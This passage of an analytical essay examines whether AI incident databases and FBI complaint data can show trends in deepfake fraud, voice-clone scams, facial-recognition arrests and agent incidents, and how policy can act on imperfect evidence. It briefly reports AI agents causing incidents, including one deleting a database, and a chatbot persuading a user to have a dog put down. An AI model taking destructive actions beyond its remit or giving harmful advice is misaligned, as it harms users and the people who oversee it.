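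**Deepfake investment scams.** The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. About 4,400 of that year's investment complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million, but there is no matching figure for 2024. Total harm from deepfake investment scams probably rose, because investment fraud as a whole grew and deepfakes became easier to make.

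The rise in complaints can't establish that the fraud itself is growing, because the share of victims who complain may have changed. Complaints about the type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with synthetic media rose from about 42,000 to 62,000. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, in which about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. If that share had risen to 7.1 percent, it would account for the whole increase. The researchers suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they decline to classify the trend based on a guess.

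**Voice-clone fraud.** According to *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026), scams that target families, such as a call from a "grandchild" in trouble, make up more of the reported incidents than famous corporate cases like the $25 million theft from the engineering firm Arup. Total harm has certainly risen since before convincing voice clones existed. Researchers would need to know how many people receive such calls to tell whether each call has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data with surveys of scam exposure, but respondents often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

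Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfakes in general from the stars that users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, had given to eight deepfake programs. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. However, stars measure interest in software, including face-swapping programs, and a gang can make thousands of calls with one program. The adjustment for attention can also remove real harm, because a wave of fraud can itself prompt people to search for deepfakes.

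The records can also generate media attention. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID) called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues recount that the *Guardian* reported on the post four days later, under a headline that called it a "study". The AI Incident Database (2026) later said that deepfake scams were prominent in reporting and "therefore reflected in our ingestion trends".

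**Facial recognition.** Mengesha and colleagues found six matching AIID entries on wrongful arrests in 2022 and six in 2024. The estimated number of people affected rose from six to between 15 and 71, because some of the later entries cover more than one person. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. The harm was therefore flat by the ACLU's count but more than doubled by the AIID-based estimate of people affected. The researchers again gave no classification.

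**AI agents.** The AIID's editors noted a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents" in their roundup for February to April 2026. The cluster came before the Hugging Face breach in July, so publicity about that breach can't explain the start of the rise in recorded incidents. Total harm from agents has probably grown, since companies have given them more work and more access.

The laboratory disclosures that followed the breach are much weaker evidence of a trend, because the companies had begun to search for such cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies which invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria may change. To estimate harm per use, a company would have to publish the number of tasks its agents carried out and the number of serious failures it found, using the same search in each period. Early in December, the OECD's monitor listed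 reports that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Such investigations could establish what happened in particular cases, but not the rate of harm per use.

### What biased records can support

Records that can't support a trend may still support other conclusions. Here they are in order, from the least demanding to the most:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
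|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One incident with a well-established cause |
| This is how it happens | Detailed and accurate accounts of a few incidents |
| It has happened at least this many times | Genuine entries, each counted once |
| This cause is more common than that one | Similar chances of being recorded, and few mix-ups between the causes |
| This risk is growing | Stable recording, few wrong entries and fixed definitions, plus a measure of exposure if the claim concerns harm per use |

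Scarcella reported for Reuters that Stephen Aarons admitted using ChatGPT to help prepare a brief in a New Mexico murder appeal, and that the brief contained invented police testimony. That one case is enough to show that such a failure can happen, no matter how many similar cases went unnoticed, provided the account of its cause is correct.

A sample also doesn't have to be representative to show how failures happen. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, read 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and derived 14 types of failure, including malicious use, hallucination and failed safety guardrails. Engineers can use these types as a checklist. However, some of the harms are partly assumed, because the researchers coded the worst case when a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a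 user to have a dog put down, they assumed that the advice was wrong.

How reliable a minimum count is depends on how well the data was cleaned. Mengesha and colleagues think that even a database with duplicates is probably a reasonable lower bound, because so many harms go unreported. That is plausible for most harms, but it assumes that unreported incidents outnumber the duplicates, an assumption that isn't needed if the duplicates have been removed. Two lower bounds also can't show whether incidents are increasing. If at least 10 incidents happened in one year and at least 30 in the next, the true number could have fallen from 500 to 200.

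Comparing causes is harder because some are easier to notice than others. Li and colleagues found that most of the generative AI incidents they studied involved problems with how people used the system, and that most harmed someone other than the user. In an earlier study they cite, which covered 639 AI incidents of all kinds, the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that generative AI causes different harms. They may well be right, but the contrast may also reflect differences in how the two studies selected and coded incidents. Li and colleagues also warn that their data are probably not representative in scope or frequency.

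Mengesha and colleagues would probably reverse the last two rows of the table, because they trust a trend in the answers to one question more than a comparison between questions. They are right about harms that are reported steadily, such as car crashes. But for most AI risks in 2025 and 2026, journalists' interest, companies' searches and the classifiers all changed within months, which can distort a trend. Comparing causes within a single year at least holds the date constant. Claims about harm per use also require a measure of exposure, which nobody has for most of these risks.

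### Acting before the data are clean

Governments can't always wait for a reliable trend. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had to act on incomplete case counts, and they did so by judging which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels do the same for AI harms, using incident records and knowledge of how companies deploy the systems. Their attempt with self-driving cars mostly identified when companies expanded or withdrew, not when the cars became more or less safe, so the method still needs testing.

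Waiting for more incidents before acting is riskiest when the harm is hard to reverse. Uber suspended its self-driving operations immediately after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Nobody could shut down deepfakes this way, because people had already copied the software thousands of times and no regulator can recall the copies. A government that waited for the raw count of deepfake incidents to surge in 2023 would have acted too late to control who had the software.

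Acting on a false trend can also cause harm. A city might restrict self-driving cars because crash reports had nearly doubled, even though the cars' crash rate had fallen by about 40 percent. If the cars also crash less than human drivers, the restriction would lead to more injuries. Mengesha and colleagues also see the opposite danger, that officials will treat "receding" or "unclassifiable" as a reason to do nothing.

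The less a safeguard costs, the less evidence of a growing risk is needed to justify it. If a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if the risk is growing, it is worthwhile when the probability of growth is above 5 percent. Many safeguards are worthwhile whether or not the risk is growing. Preventing harmful replies to suicidal users would be worth a great deal whether there were 2.4 million such conversations a year or 4 million, and separating an agent from live data is sensible after an agent has deleted even one database.

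Expensive measures that are hard to undo, such as banning a type of system, need stronger evidence that the harm is large or growing. Governments could start collecting that evidence now by requiring companies to report how much people use their systems, as California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles driven. This would help even if incident reporting stayed patchy, because usage, or exposure, is the only term in the equation that companies can usually get from their own records.
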